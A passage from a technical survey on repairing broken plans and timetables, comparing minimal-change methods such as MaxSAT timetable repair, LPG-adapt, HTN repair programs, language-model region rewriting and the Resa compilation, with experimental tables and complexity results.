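where *v* is 1 for each hour by which a class moves, 2 for each day, and a tiny amount for a change of room. Phillips and colleagues tried this on timetables from the University of Auckland with about 2,300 classes in 2010 and 5,000 in 2013.

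| Auckland timetable | Classes without a place | Classes moved in time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, semester 1 | 26 | 33 | 0.9 s |
| 2010, semester 2 | 23 | 33 | 0.5 s |
| 2013, semester 1 | 33 | 52 | 5.2 s |
| 2013, semester 2 | 110 | 140 | 33.2 s |
| 2013, after losing two rooms | 52 | 38 | 5.9 s |

The program placed every class, and most moves were by a single hour. But each repair is minimal only within its neighbourhood, and the program handles trouble spots one at a time, so a smaller repair of the whole timetable may exist. The program is fast partly because universities use their rooms in only about half of the available periods, which usually leaves many possible repairs.

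An Auckland case is relevant to approved properties because the closer repair broke something that people wanted. Two popular courses outgrew their rooms, leaving five lectures without a room. The program solved the problem with six one-hour moves, but three courses then no longer met at the same hour throughout the week. Every course kept its regular hour only after Phillips and colleagues added a penalty for losing it to the program's objective. That repair needed seven one-hour moves and one move to another day, which raised the disruption from 6 to 9.

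Lemos and colleagues express the whole timetable as a single maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, using true-or-false statements such as "class 12 meets in room 4". The solver must satisfy all the hard conditions while maximizing the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies. For the talks, the hard conditions would be the rules, and the soft ones would be "A is in slot 1", "B is in slot 2" and "C is in slot 3". Only one of these three can hold, so two talks must change.

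Lemos and colleagues used timetables from a 2019 international competition and made 50 damaged versions of each, in which roughly a fifth of the assigned times or a quarter of the assigned rooms were no longer available. The solver had found original timetables for 20 of the 30 competition problems within its limit of 6,000 seconds, without proving any of them optimal. It found an optimal repair for every damaged version. Average repair times ranged from 81 to 4,115 seconds when rooms were lost and from 40 to 5,466 seconds when assigned times were lost. An integer-programming method that they adapted for comparison was much slower and solved fewer cases.

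The size of the repairs varied even more than the time they took. For one timetable, the average distance was 20 after lost rooms but 6,777 after lost times. That university has only about 500 classes, so the score must count something finer than moved classes. Lemos and colleagues attribute the jump to the many constraints that force classes to share a week, day or hour, which mean that one lost time can lead to a chain of moves. Because even a minimal repair can be very large, a reviewer who allows an executor to make minimal repairs hasn't limited how much of the schedule may change.

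### How hard the closest solution is

The task becomes harder when the solution has to be the closest one. Hebrard and colleagues proved that it is then complete for the class FP^NP[log *n*], meaning that it is as hard as anything in that class. The class contains the tasks that a fast program can do if it gets instant answers to a logarithmic number of questions in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. Finding the closest solution is in FP^NP[log *n*] because "Is there a solution with at most *k* changes?" is a question in NP, and a program can find the minimum *k* by halving the range with each question. This takes about ten questions for a schedule with 1,000 activities.

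Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, the largest group in which everyone is connected to everyone else. It amounts to the following. Imagine that an organiser has invited everyone to a dinner and then learns which pairs refuse to sit together. Each guest is a variable with the value 1 for "invited" or 0 for "not invited", and each quarrel forbids two guests from both having the value 1. The valid guest list closest to the original one cancels the fewest invitations, so it contains the largest group without a quarrel. Finding that group is hard. Finding some valid guest list is trivial, because the organiser can cancel everyone. Closeness can thus turn an easy problem into a hard one. (Action plans raise complexity questions of their own, which come up later.)

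These are worst-case results, and the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of constraint and on how far away the solution is. *Minimal Distance of Propositional Models* (Behrisch, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) studies the problem for different families of constraints on true-or-false variables. It distinguishes between finding the solution nearest to an assignment that may violate the constraints and finding an alternative to an assignment that still satisfies them. *On the hardness of losing weight*, by Krokhin and Marx, asks whether there is a better solution within a given distance of the old one, where "better" means that fewer variables have the value 1. For many kinds of constraint, this problem is NP-hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the running time grows explosively only with the permitted distance and not with the size of the whole problem. It may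 therefore be practical to repair a large timetable that needs three changes, even if a smaller one that needs thirty is out of reach.

### Rejoining the old schedule

Phillips and colleagues keep the search small by reopening only the times and rooms around the problem. In match-up scheduling, which Bean, Birge and colleagues developed for factories in 1991, the scheduler responds to a breakdown by picking a later time *T* and rearranging only the jobs before it. The aim is for the factory to be in exactly the state the old schedule called for at *T*, so that everyone can follow that schedule from then on. If this is impossible, or possible only at great expense, the scheduler tries a later time. PLANEX similarly steered the Stanford robot back to a point from which the rest of its plan would work.

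The case for match-up is that, if costs add up over time, the end of an optimal schedule is itself optimal from the state in which it begins. Once the factory is back in the state the old schedule planned for, it can do no better than follow that schedule. The whole repair is optimal if returning to that state also minimizes the total cost of dealing with the breakdown, before and after *T*. This is plausible when the old schedule was optimal and has enough idle time to absorb the delay, and no further breakdown occurs before *T*. A factory with half an hour to spare in each shift needs four shifts to make up a two-hour stoppage. If its machines fail every other shift, it may never catch up, and the old schedule is then a poor target. The same is true if prices or orders have changed so much that the old schedule is no longer worth returning to.

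Match-up is attractive for an approved schedule because the reviewer needs to look only at the stretch before *T*. But this depends on what counts as returning to the same state. In the database plan, the state before the migration includes a copy of the data on S1. Fix A has no copy and Fix B has one on S2, so both fail a strict comparison. If the executor compares only the facts that later steps need, both pass. To accept Fix B and reject Fix A, the executor has to check whether a copy of the old data exists on any store.

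## How planners repair a broken plan

A planner has to decide which old steps to keep, which to drop and which new ones to add, unlike someone who repairs a timetable. Most repair programs start from the old plan, try changes near the failure first and search more widely only if those don't work. The result often resembles the old plan but may not be the closest plan available, because the programs accept a repair that works without checking whether a closer one exists.

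### Local search from the old plan

LPG-adapt, the program Fox and colleagues used in their 2006 experiments, is a version of the planner LPG. LPG works on a planning graph, which *Planning through Stochastic Local Search and Action Graphs in LPG* (2003) defines as a graph whose levels alternate between facts and actions. An action graph is a selection of those actions and represents a plan that may still have flaws, such as an action with an unmet precondition.

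LPG-adapt starts with the old plan's action graph. It picks a flaw, such as an action whose condition isn't met, and considers fixing it either by adding an action that supplies the condition or by removing the action that needs it. It estimates how much more repair each resulting graph would need and usually chooses the one that needs the least, but sometimes it chooses at random to avoid getting stuck. When no flaws remain, the graph is a valid plan.

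In the database migration, the only flaw is that S1 has no space for the backup. Deleting the backup step removes this flaw and creates no new one, since nothing in the model uses the copy, so the search can end after one move, with Fix A. If the modeler makes "a copy of the data exists on some store" a precondition of the migration, deleting the backup step leaves that precondition unsupported. The search then has to continue until it finds another way to make a copy, such as mounting S2 and backing up there.

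Local search can miss a repair that exists, and it can't prove that none exists. Because some of its moves are random, the same failure may lead to different repairs on different runs, which makes it harder for a reviewer to predict what the executor will do.

Fox and colleagues found that repair kept plans much more stable than replanning did, judging by the figures cited in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026). In DriverLog-Time, a delivery domain with timed actions, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the old plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. In some cases replanning kept only 15 to 20 per cent of the old plan, and the advantage of repair grew with problem size. The first-step figures matter to people waiting to begin, but they come from one domain and don't cover later steps.

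These experiments also left out failures in the middle of a plan. Goldman and colleagues point out that the 2006 program could only react to changes between the end of planning and the start of execution. They extended it by giving it the state at the moment of failure and the remaining steps. Repair again produced plans closer to the original than replanning did, but LPG was clearly faster at repairing than at replanning in only one of the three test domains. In the other two, both methods took a few hundredths of a second, too little to show a difference.

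### Removing steps before adding new ones

*Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2005) divides repair into removing steps that stand in the way and adding steps that reach the goal. In its example, a driver leaving for a meeting finds that the car has a flat tyre. Changing the tyre only adds steps. If that would take too long, the driver has to drop the drive and take a taxi. Ordinary planners can already add steps, so van der Krogt and de Weerdt supplied a procedure for removing them, which uses the planner's own estimate of how far an unfinished plan is from a solution.

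The number of combinations of steps grows exponentially, so the program doesn't try them all. It starts at the edges of the plan, with steps that depend directly on the initial state and steps whose effects are goals or unused. It estimates how much planning the remainder would need after removing each of these, and passes the most promising remainder to the planner. If the planner can't complete any of the remainders, the program removes larger groups by following the causal links inwards from the edges, and it merges groups that overlap. If every attempt fails, it discards the whole plan and starts from scratch.

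The backup in the database plan depends on the free space in the initial state, and nothing uses its effect, so it is at the edge in both respects. The program would try removing it in the first round. The remaining five steps need no further planning, so they would get the best possible score, and the program would choose Fix A.

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added their procedure to a planner called VHPOP and tested it on more than 250 problems in which a robot moves balls between rooms or vehicles deliver cargo. Each problem was a slightly altered version of one with a known plan. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases, and it solved some problems that VHPOP couldn't solve from scratch within 200 seconds. In one exception, a delivery problem, repair backtracked 228 times, compared with 45 for planning from scratch, because the planner's estimates were misleading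 when it started from the leftover steps.

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt also compared their program with GPG, an earlier system by two of Fox's co-authors. GPG keeps the beginning of the old plan, as far as it can still run, and an end section that reaches the goals. It removes everything from the first inconsistent action to the last and tries to plan across the gap, widening it if no plan fits. So if a plan has two small flaws far apart, GPG can discard many sound steps between them. On average, van der Krogt and de Weerdt's program was two to four times as fast as GPG in every domain except one with rockets, where it took about twice as long.

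The repaired plans were slightly longer than new ones. In one of the ball problems, the old plan takes a ball from room A to room B, and then the goal changes to room C. The program minimises the estimated planning work that remains, so it keeps the old steps and adds three more to pick the ball up in B, move to C and drop it there. The ball's journey then takes six steps. Going back to the point before the robot picked up the ball would have led to a four-step journey, but would have left more planning to do.

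Some systems repair a plan without removing any approved steps. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe O-Plan, which checks the effects of each action during execution. When an effect that a later step needs is missing, O-Plan pauses, inserts a ready-made repair plan, such as one for replacing a broken engine, and then resumes the original plan. O-Plan can't recover from failures that nobody has prepared for, so if S1 is full, it needs a ready-made plan for freeing space there.

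### Repair inside a task hierarchy

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a task into subtasks until only executable actions remain. A "method" is a rule for breaking up one kind of task when certain conditions hold. The planner's choices form a tree with the actions as its leaves.

The tree can rule out repairs that a flat list of steps would allow. Suppose the method for moving the database has three subtasks in a fixed order: protect the data, convert the data and restore the service. One method for protecting the data backs it up to S1, and the other mounts S2 and backs it up there. When S1 turns out to be full, an HTN repair program tries the other method, which gives Fix B. Fix A is impossible because no method skips the protection, and the late backup is impossible because the order is fixed. The modeler didn't have to list the backup as a goal or a precondition, because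 protecting the data is already a task.

The plan can lose this protection if S2 is also unavailable. The program then moves up the tree and looks for another way to move the database, and it may choose a method that replicates the data to a new server but has no subtask for protecting the data.

SHOPFixer, by Goldman and colleagues, repairs plans made by the HTN planner SHOP3. It uses the causal links that SHOP3 records to find the first task that an unexpected event has broken, then goes back to the point where the planner chose that task. It can skip any decisions in between that are unrelated to the failure, which is known as backjumping, whereas chronological backtracking would undo decisions one at a time, starting with the most recent. SHOPFixer keeps the actions already executed, since they can't be undone, and replans from the smallest part of the plan tree that contains the failure.

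Starting with the smallest part of the tree doesn't ensure the smallest change. If the first workable method for protecting the data takes ten steps, SHOPFixer accepts it even if another takes two. SHOPFixer also loses the details of the tasks that follow the repaired one under the same parent. In the example, repairing "protect the data" means planning "convert the data" and "restore the service" again. SHOP3 may well rebuild them as they were, but this isn't guaranteed.

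SHOPFixer sometimes repairs plans that aren't broken. Suppose a step requires some employee to be at a monitoring station, and two are there. The causal link names only one of them, so if that employee leaves, SHOPFixer treats the step as broken even though the other is still there. Goldman and colleagues accept such false alarms because ruling them all out could require far more computation.

IPyHOPPER repairs plans without using causal links. Its predecessor replanned the whole remaining tree after a failure, and Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, changed it to keep more of the old plan. IPyHOPPER goes to the task whose method produced the failed action and tries that task's other methods in the current state. It moves up to the next task only if all of them fail. Once it has a replacement, it simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any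 further action that fails, continuing until the simulation succeeds or no options remain at the top of the tree.

The two programs also check different conditions. SHOPFixer requires the conditions of both actions and methods to hold, whereas IPyHOPPER checks only those of actions. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* proves that IPyHOPPER can therefore produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and sometimes others. This extra freedom may be unwelcome when the plan has been approved. Suppose the method for converting the data applies only while a maintenance window is open, and the window closes right after the backup. Every remaining action can still run, so IPyHOPPER makes no repair. SHOPFixer detects that the method's condition no longer holds and searches for an alternative.

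### A stricter definition of repair

In *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, Höller, Bercher and colleagues instead turn the repair into a new planning problem that an ordinary HTN planner can solve. Later researchers call this approach REWRITE. In the new problem, the effects of the last executed action include whatever went wrong. Every solution must begin with exactly the actions the executor has already carried out, and the methods must be able to generate the whole sequence, including those actions, from the original tasks.

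The last condition is what makes the definition stricter. Suppose a method breaks a task into *a*, *b*, *c*, and after *b* the action *c* becomes impossible. Another method breaks the same task into *a*′, *b*′, *c*′. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can treat the first attempt as a failure and start the task again, which gives

*a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′.

Under REWRITE this is not a repair, because no method generates that sequence. In HTN planning, a solution must follow from the methods as well as reach the desired state. *HTN Plan Repair Using Unmodified Planning Systems* points out that a planner therefore can't discard the old plan and start afresh from the new state, because the actions already carried out are part of the solution.

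A reviewer might prefer this definition if she has approved the methods as well as the plan. Suppose the methods are safety procedures, and one of them forbids replication after someone has stopped the application. REWRITE would respect that rule even if the executor had stopped the application under another procedure. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER might join the start of one procedure to the whole of another, producing a sequence that nobody has considered.

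But the rule also excludes harmless repairs. In one test problem, a satellite's instrument loses its calibration after the satellite has turned towards its target. The obvious solution is to calibrate it again, but the methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so they can't generate two calibrations in a row, and REWRITE finds no repair. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter definition is arguably more correct, but say its limitations could also be called counterintuitive.

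REWRITE can assign the executed actions to a different method from the one that originally produced them, so it finds some repairs that the other two programs can't. It also does nothing to keep the rest of the old plan. When S1 turns out to be full, the executor hasn't completed any steps, so REWRITE doesn't have to preserve anything. Using it then amounts to planning from scratch, and Fix C is as acceptable as Fix B.

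### Coverage and run times

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* tests the three programs in three domains. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and images on a planet. In Satellite, satellites take pictures of targets, and in Openstacks, a manufacturer fills orders for combinations of products. The researchers ran each problem 50 times with one random disruption at a random point in the plan, and stopped any program still running after 300 seconds.

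| Domain | Runs | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

REWRITE and IPyHOPPER usually failed for different reasons. In 91 of its 98 failures in Rovers, REWRITE proved that its definition allowed no repair. IPyHOPPER proved this in 18 of its 75 failures and ran out of time in the rest. On the last Rovers problem, IPyHOPPER succeeded in 36 per cent of runs, while SHOPFixer succeeded in all of them. A likely reason is IPyHOPPER's chronological backtracking, which can spend a long time revising decisions unrelated to the failure.

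REWRITE did well in Openstacks partly because the researchers had added an action to the domain that puts an order back to "waiting". They added it so that the upsets wouldn't make the problems unsolvable, but it also gave REWRITE a legitimate way to restart an order. How often a program finds a repair thus depends on whether the modeler has provided for recovery. The researchers note that people generally don't write planning domains with repair in mind.

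IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on Satellite and Rovers, even though it runs in interpreted Python and SHOPFixer in compiled Lisp. SHOPFixer's causal links helped on the harder problems, especially in Openstacks. REWRITE was usually the slowest, since it has to work out from scratch how the methods could have produced the actions already carried out. The researchers advise caution about REWRITE's times because they had to write their own implementation, and the original developers had aimed for a clean definition rather than speed.

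The comparison doesn't measure how much of the old plan each program kept, so SHOPFixer's 100 per cent success rate means only that it always found a valid repair.

### Language models that rewrite one region

SHOPFixer and the other planners need an exact model of what each action requires and does. Language models can repair plans without one, but they often rewrite the whole plan, which may change parts that were fine. Some newer systems therefore limit which part the language model may rewrite.

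Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-AND-PATCH*, treat repair as filling a gap in a text. The plan is a structured document in which every step has a number, an action and an expected observation. If execution fails, the executor, which is a separate language model, reads the record of what happened, marks the steps that need revision and explains what is wrong with them. The planner then writes a replacement ρ for the marked region. The new plan is

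τ′ = τ_pre ‖ ρ ‖ τ_post,

where τ_pre and τ_post are the text before and after the region, and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. Everything outside the region stays word for word as it was. The replacement can be longer or shorter than the original.

Marking a region limits where the plan can change, but it doesn't minimise the change. If the executor marks only step 1 of the database plan, steps 2 to 6 will survive, but the planner could fill the gap with a backup to S2 or with something useless. The formal model in the earlier examples contains no reason to back up a database before overwriting it. A language model may have learned why people do this, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it uses what it learned. The executor could also mark too much, or the wrong step.

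Kumar and colleagues tested two planners of this kind. One is a diffusion language model, which fills in many missing words in parallel and uses the text on both sides of the gap. The other is a conventional left-to-right model that they trained to also use the text after the gap. The tests used household tasks in ALFWorld, crafting tasks in TextCraft, and travel and scheduling problems in Natural Plan.

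| Test | Who chose the region | Diffusion: repairs that worked | Left-to-right: repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | a judge with a correct plan | 28.4% | 27.7% |
| ALFWorld | the executor | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| TextCraft | a judge with a correct plan | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| TextCraft | the executor | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Natural Plan | the researchers, by blanking out part of a correct plan | 53.7% | 27.0% |

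The executor seems to do better in TextCraft because the rows for the judge and the executor cover different sets of failures. On the 175 failures that both handled, letting the executor choose the region lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for the diffusion planner and 8.6 points for the other planner. Finding the right region to change is therefore a substantial part of the difficulty. The diffusion planner's large lead in Natural Plan came mainly from trip planning, and neither planner had special training for that test.

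These rates are far below those of the HTN programs, but the tasks are different and the HTN programs had exact models. Both planners are also small, with eight billion parameters each, so we can't infer much from these results about what the strongest models of 2026 could do. The household and crafting tests were lenient in letting every repaired plan start again from the initial state of the task, which an executor can't do if it has already overwritten a database.

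In a long task, the step that visibly fails may not be the one that needs repair. An agent might read a wrong file name early on and use it in several later steps, and correcting only the last of them would leave the cause in place. Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent an agent's decisions as a graph in which the edges show which results each decision used. Both the decisions and the edges can contain errors, and each kind can cause more of the other. Song and Cai describe this spread with a 2 × 2 matrix **B**, whose largest eigenvalue

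ρ(**B**) = ½ [*L*_X + *M*_A + √((*L*_X − *M*_A)² + 4 *L*_A *M*_X)]

is the factor by which errors tend to grow from one step to the next. *L*_X and *M*_A say how strongly each kind of error reproduces itself, while *L*_A and *M*_X say how strongly each feeds the other. If *L*_X and *M*_A are both 0.8, either kind of error would die out by itself. But if the product of *L*_A and *M*_X is 0.09, the factor is 1.1 and the errors grow.

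Their program, ReCore, looks for a connected group of decisions whose correction would lower this factor the most. It starts from a few suspicious decisions and adds neighbours one at a time, up to a fixed limit, then removes any that don't help. The language model receives only the selected group and its immediate connections. On synthetic graphs, ReCore recovered as well as a model given the entire graph, while using up to 7.4 times fewer tokens (units of text) per successful repair. ReCore depends on signals that show how wrong the intermediate steps are, which real agents often don't have.

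ReCore's fixed limit lets a reviewer cap how many decisions a repair may change. But ReCore adds decisions to the repair greedily, so it may miss a smaller group that would work as well. It also chooses them by their effect on errors rather than by how little of the plan would change.

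## Computing the closest valid plan

None of the repair programs described so far can show that no closer repair exists. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method that can, and they extended it in *Optimally stable plan repair* (2025). Given a planning problem *P* and an old plan π, they look for

π* = arg min *D*(π, π′), over all plans π′ that solve *P*,

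where *D* is Fox's count of dropped and added steps.

Saetti and Scala translate, or "compile", the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which each action has a cost. The costs are set so that a plan's total cost equals its distance from the old plan. Any existing planner guaranteed to find the cheapest plan will then find the closest repair.

### How the translation works

The translation, Resa (for "repair for stability"), splits planning into two stages. The planner first builds the repaired plan, then accounts for every old step it left out.

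| Action | When the planner can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free copy of an old step | first stage, once per old step | 0 |
| Action that the old plan doesn't contain | first stage | 1 |
| Surplus copy of an old action | first stage, after its free copies have run out | 1 |
| Switch | once, to end the first stage | 0 |
| Give-up action, one per old step | second stage, if the plan hasn't used that step | 1 |

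The second stage resembles a method from *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014), which showed that planners need no special machinery for soft goals, which a plan may miss at a penalty. The method replaces each soft goal with a compulsory dummy goal that the planner can reach in two ways. A "collect" action adds no penalty but requires the soft goal to be true, and a "forgo" action adds the penalty. Resa treats the old steps as soft goals. Talamadupula and colleagues had done the same in their warehouse experiment, but with a planner that doesn't guarantee the best plan.

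Resa keeps track of all this with extra facts. The fact *w* is true during the first stage, and the switch makes it false. The fact *d*ᵢ means that the planner has accounted for old step *i*, either by using it or by giving it up. A counter *p*(*a*, *k*) means that the planner has used *k* free copies of action *a*. If step *i* of the old plan is action *a*, and *a* occurs *k* times before it, the free copy has

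preconditions: pre(*a*) ∧ *w* ∧ *p*(*a*, *k*)

effects: eff(*a*), *d*ᵢ, *p*(*a*, *k* + 1), ¬*p*(*a*, *k*).

The new goal is *G* ∧ *d*₁ ∧ … ∧ *d*ₙ, the original goal plus an account of all *n* old steps.

The counters matter when a plan repeats an action. If the old plan checks the data twice, the first two checks in the new plan add nothing to the distance between the plans, and a third adds 1.

### The database plan again

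For the six-step migration plan, Resa adds six free copies, six give-up actions, the switch and 19 bookkeeping facts. The free copy of the backup still requires free space on S1, so the planner can't use it. The free copies of the other five steps work as before. The cheapest solution is therefore

stop the application, migrate, check, start the application, notify users, switch, give up the backup,

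with a cost of 1. Without the bookkeeping, this is Fix A. No solution costs 0, because that would require all six old steps. The other two fixes cost more:

| Repair | New actions | Old steps given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | none | backup to S1 | 1 |
| Fix B | mount S2; back up to S2 | backup to S1 | 3 |
| Fix C | replicate; switch the application over | backup to S1, stop, migrate, start | 6 |

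So an optimal planner would prove that the plan without a backup is the closest valid plan. With the clean-up job in the model, Resa would return the late backup at cost 0, because the planner can use the free copies in any order that their preconditions allow.

The free copies keep the original preconditions, so the modeler can rule out Fix A and the late backup by adding a precondition to the migration that a copy of the data exists. This doesn't require changing Resa, and it makes Fix B the lowest-cost solution.

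### Why the cheapest solution is the closest plan

The method is sound, meaning that every solution of the translated problem contains a valid repair. Each copy of an action keeps its original preconditions and effects, and the switch and give-up actions change only bookkeeping facts. Removing the bookkeeping from a solution therefore leaves a plan that solves the original problem.

The method is also complete, meaning that it can represent every valid repair. Any such plan can be converted, step by step, into a solution of the translated problem. A step that matches an old step not yet used becomes the zero-cost copy, and any other step becomes the copy with cost 1. The switch comes next, followed by one give-up action for each old step that is still missing.

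Finally, a solution's cost equals *D*(π, π′), because the new and surplus actions cost |π′ \ π| in total and the give-up actions cost |π \ π′|. A lower-cost solution would therefore be a closer plan. The translation is also compact, since its additions grow only in proportion to the length of the old plan.

Saetti and Scala offer two variants for the same task. S-Resa makes the copy with cost 1 available without checking whether the free copies have run out. A planner can therefore use that copy while a free one remains, but the lowest-cost solution is still the closest plan. L-Resa keeps general action templates, such as "back up database *x* to store *y*", instead of listing every combination of objects. This made some problem descriptions more than a hundred times shorter, although planners solved fewer problems with it overall.

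### Several approved plans

When an organisation has validated several plans for the same job, M-Resa can take them all and look for the valid plan closest to any one of them. Each solution starts with a free action that selects the plan to adapt, and only that plan's steps are then available as free copies. A final free action confirms that the planner has used or given up every step of the selected plan.

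Suppose the reviewer has approved both the six-step migration and Fix C as complete procedures. When S1 fills up, M-Resa returns Fix C at distance 0, because it is an approved plan that still works. The executor doesn't have to alter the six-step plan. But M-Resa treats all approved plans as equally good in the new situation. If the reviewer approved Fix C only for weekends, the modeler has to add that condition.

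Extra plans also make the search harder. With the planner Delfi, replanning solved 243 problems in the 2025 experiments, while M-Resa solved 196 with two old plans and 181 with five.

### Tests on competition problems

Saetti and Scala took their problems from seven domains in the 2018 International Planning Competition. They used the shortest plan from the competition as the old plan and disturbed the starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions. Each run was limited to 1,800 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory. For replanning, the same planners worked on the disturbed problem and ignored the old plan.

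Two of the planners guarantee a lowest-cost plan. One, A*, repeatedly extends the unfinished plan with the lowest sum of its cost so far and the estimated cost of finishing it. *Online Planner Selection with Graph Neural Networks and Adaptive Scheduling* (2018) notes that the result is certain to have the lowest cost if the estimate is never too high. Saetti and Scala used a "blind" A*, which has no informative estimate. The other planner, Delfi, won the 2018 competition and uses a neural network to predict which of several planners will solve a given problem in time.

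| Random actions | Problems | A*, replanning | A*, repair | Delfi, replanning | Delfi, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 83 |
| 2 | 106 | 62 | 65 | 82 | 75 |
| 5 | 106 | 59 | 53 | 79 | 71 |
| Reported total | 318 | 181 | 193 | 243 | 222 |

(The three figures for repair with Delfi add up to 229. The reported total of 222 matches the results for the individual domains.)

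With A*, repair did better after small disturbances and worse after large ones. Under Resa, blind A* first explores the plan beginnings with the lowest penalty, which are those that reuse old steps. This helps when most old steps are still useful. Saetti and Scala suspect that after five random actions, favouring old steps leads the search towards actions that no longer help.

Repair with A* had a much larger advantage in Saetti and Scala's 2022 experiments, where it solved 189 problems and replanning solved 118. Most of the difference between the two years comes from replanning, which solved 181 in 2025. In the 2022 experiments, Delfi usually explored fewer possibilities when repairing than when replanning. The problem seemed to be its preprocessing, which took a long time on Resa's fully spelled-out lists of actions.

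These results suggest that finding the closest plan is often about as practical as finding the lowest-cost new one. But both are difficult, and even Delfi failed to find the closest plan for about 30 per cent of the problems. An executor that has to act within half an hour therefore needs a fallback.

### How close the repairs were

Saetti and Scala also ran "satisficing" planners, which produce a good enough plan but don't guarantee an optimal one. One of these was LAMA, which they stopped after its first search in this part of the experiment. The table gives the average distance from the old plan over only the problems that both repair and replanning solved.

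| Domain | A*, replanning | A*, repair | LAMA, replanning | LAMA, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 35.0 | 3.0 | 46.1 | 6.3 |
| Caldera | 3.8 | 0 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Data-Net | 2.9 | 1.8 | 123.2 | 28.8 |
| Nurikabe | 9.7 | 2.3 | 65.5 | 8.6 |
| Settlers | 8.7 | 2.0 | 111.3 | 71.9 |
| Spider | 29.3 | 1.7 | 315.1 | 227.0 |
| Termes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 683.2 | 1,028 |

The optimal repairs are often very close to the old plan. The most favourable result, in Agricola, rests on at most seven problems, because replanning with A* solved no more than that. Some of the disturbances were also harmless. In Caldera, the average distance of 0 means that the old actions were still enough in every problem counted. Replanning still changed almost four steps on average there, because its search did not favour the old plan over others that were just as good.

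LPG-adapt, the local-search repair program, can't handle actions whose effects depend on conditions, so it could be compared with Resa on only three domains. Both programs had the full 1,800 seconds, and LPG-adapt could use the time to improve its repair.

| Domain | Solved, LPG-adapt | Solved, Resa with Delfi | Distance, LPG-adapt | Distance, Resa with Delfi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 16 | 13 | 110.0 | 18.0 |
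| Data-Net | 48 | 48 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Termes | 54 | 37 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

LPG-adapt found more repairs, and in Termes they were almost as close to the old plan as the optimal ones. In Agricola they were about six times as far from it as the optimal ones. Without an optimal repair for comparison, an executor using LPG-adapt could not tell whether its repair was near the minimum distance or well above it.

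### What went wrong in Termes

In Termes, a robot builds towers out of blocks, and the plans can be very long. When LAMA was set to minimise the distance from the old plan, its plans were farther from it (1,028) than when LAMA planned without reference to the old plan (683). LAMA also solved fewer problems when minimising distance, 27 instead of 42.

Much closer plans existed in Termes, where Saetti and Scala reported an average distance of 0.74 for LPG-adapt. LAMA's reported average in the same comparison was again 1,028, even though it could keep improving its plans for the full half hour. In their 2022 test on smaller Termes problems, the averages were 0.79 for LPG-adapt and 108 for LAMA.

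They conjecture that very long old plans don't give LAMA's search any useful guidance. This is plausible given how LAMA works. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes its first search as greedy, meaning that it continues from whichever state looks nearest to the goal and largely ignores the cost of the actions taken to get there. A hundred unnecessary moves therefore have little effect on the search if the next state looks promising. LAMA's later searches do take past costs into account, but they may run out of time before they find anything much better.

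Zero-cost actions can also make the search harder to guide. Richter and Westphal point out that if every action has zero cost, an estimate based purely on cost is the same for every state and gives the search no direction. LAMA reduces the problem by also estimating how many steps remain. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (2011) argues that very low-cost actions systematically mislead cost-based search. Resa assigns zero cost to every step of the old plan, and a long plan has hundreds of them. Neither work tested Resa, so this explanation is likely but not established.

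Replanning may have ended closer to the original plan because it produced shorter plans. When two plans share few steps, the distance between them is nearly their combined length, so replacing a 500-step plan with an unrelated one of the same length gives a distance of about 1,000. A shorter unrelated plan would have a smaller distance without preserving any more of the original.

### Minimising without a guarantee

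The Termes results show that telling a planner to minimise distance doesn't limit how far the plan it returns can be from the original. LAMA had the right objective, since its costs under Resa matched the distance exactly, but its search didn't get near the minimum. The same happened in Data-Net. LAMA's repairs there were much closer to the original plan than its new plans were, but their distance averaged 28.6 in the comparison with LPG-adapt, whose repairs averaged 6.3.

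Simplifying the objective can also lead to more disruptive plans, as Pozanco and colleagues found when they translated their measure of disruption into action costs. Their exact version, which checks every fact in the model after the plan has reached its goal, solved at most 138 of 1,847 problems, compared with 948 for ordinary planning. A simpler version counts changes as they happen and solved up to 893, but it also counts changes that later actions undo. In one small example it counts 5 changes when the true number is 3. As a result, it sometimes produced a more disruptive plan than ordinary planning did, even with an optimal planner. Resa avoids this inaccuracy, and it leaves less to the end than the exact version does, because it counts new actions immediately and delays counting only the omitted steps.

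An executor that can't wait for an optimal planner can still use Resa's costs, because even a suboptimal solution's cost under Resa equals its distance from the approved plan. The executor can report that distance and stop if it exceeds the reviewer's limit. It can also run ordinary replanning and LPG-adapt alongside Resa and keep the closest of the three plans. In Termes, this would have replaced most of LAMA's thousand-step rewrites with repairs that changed a step or two, although only an optimal planner could have shown that no closer plan existed.

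## Why a close repair can be as hard to find as a new plan

The more successful of Saetti and Scala's two optimal planners still often failed to find the closest repair. Better planners may fail less often, but some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain with any planner. Complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, helps to separate that difficulty from the limitations of particular planners.

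### How hard planning is

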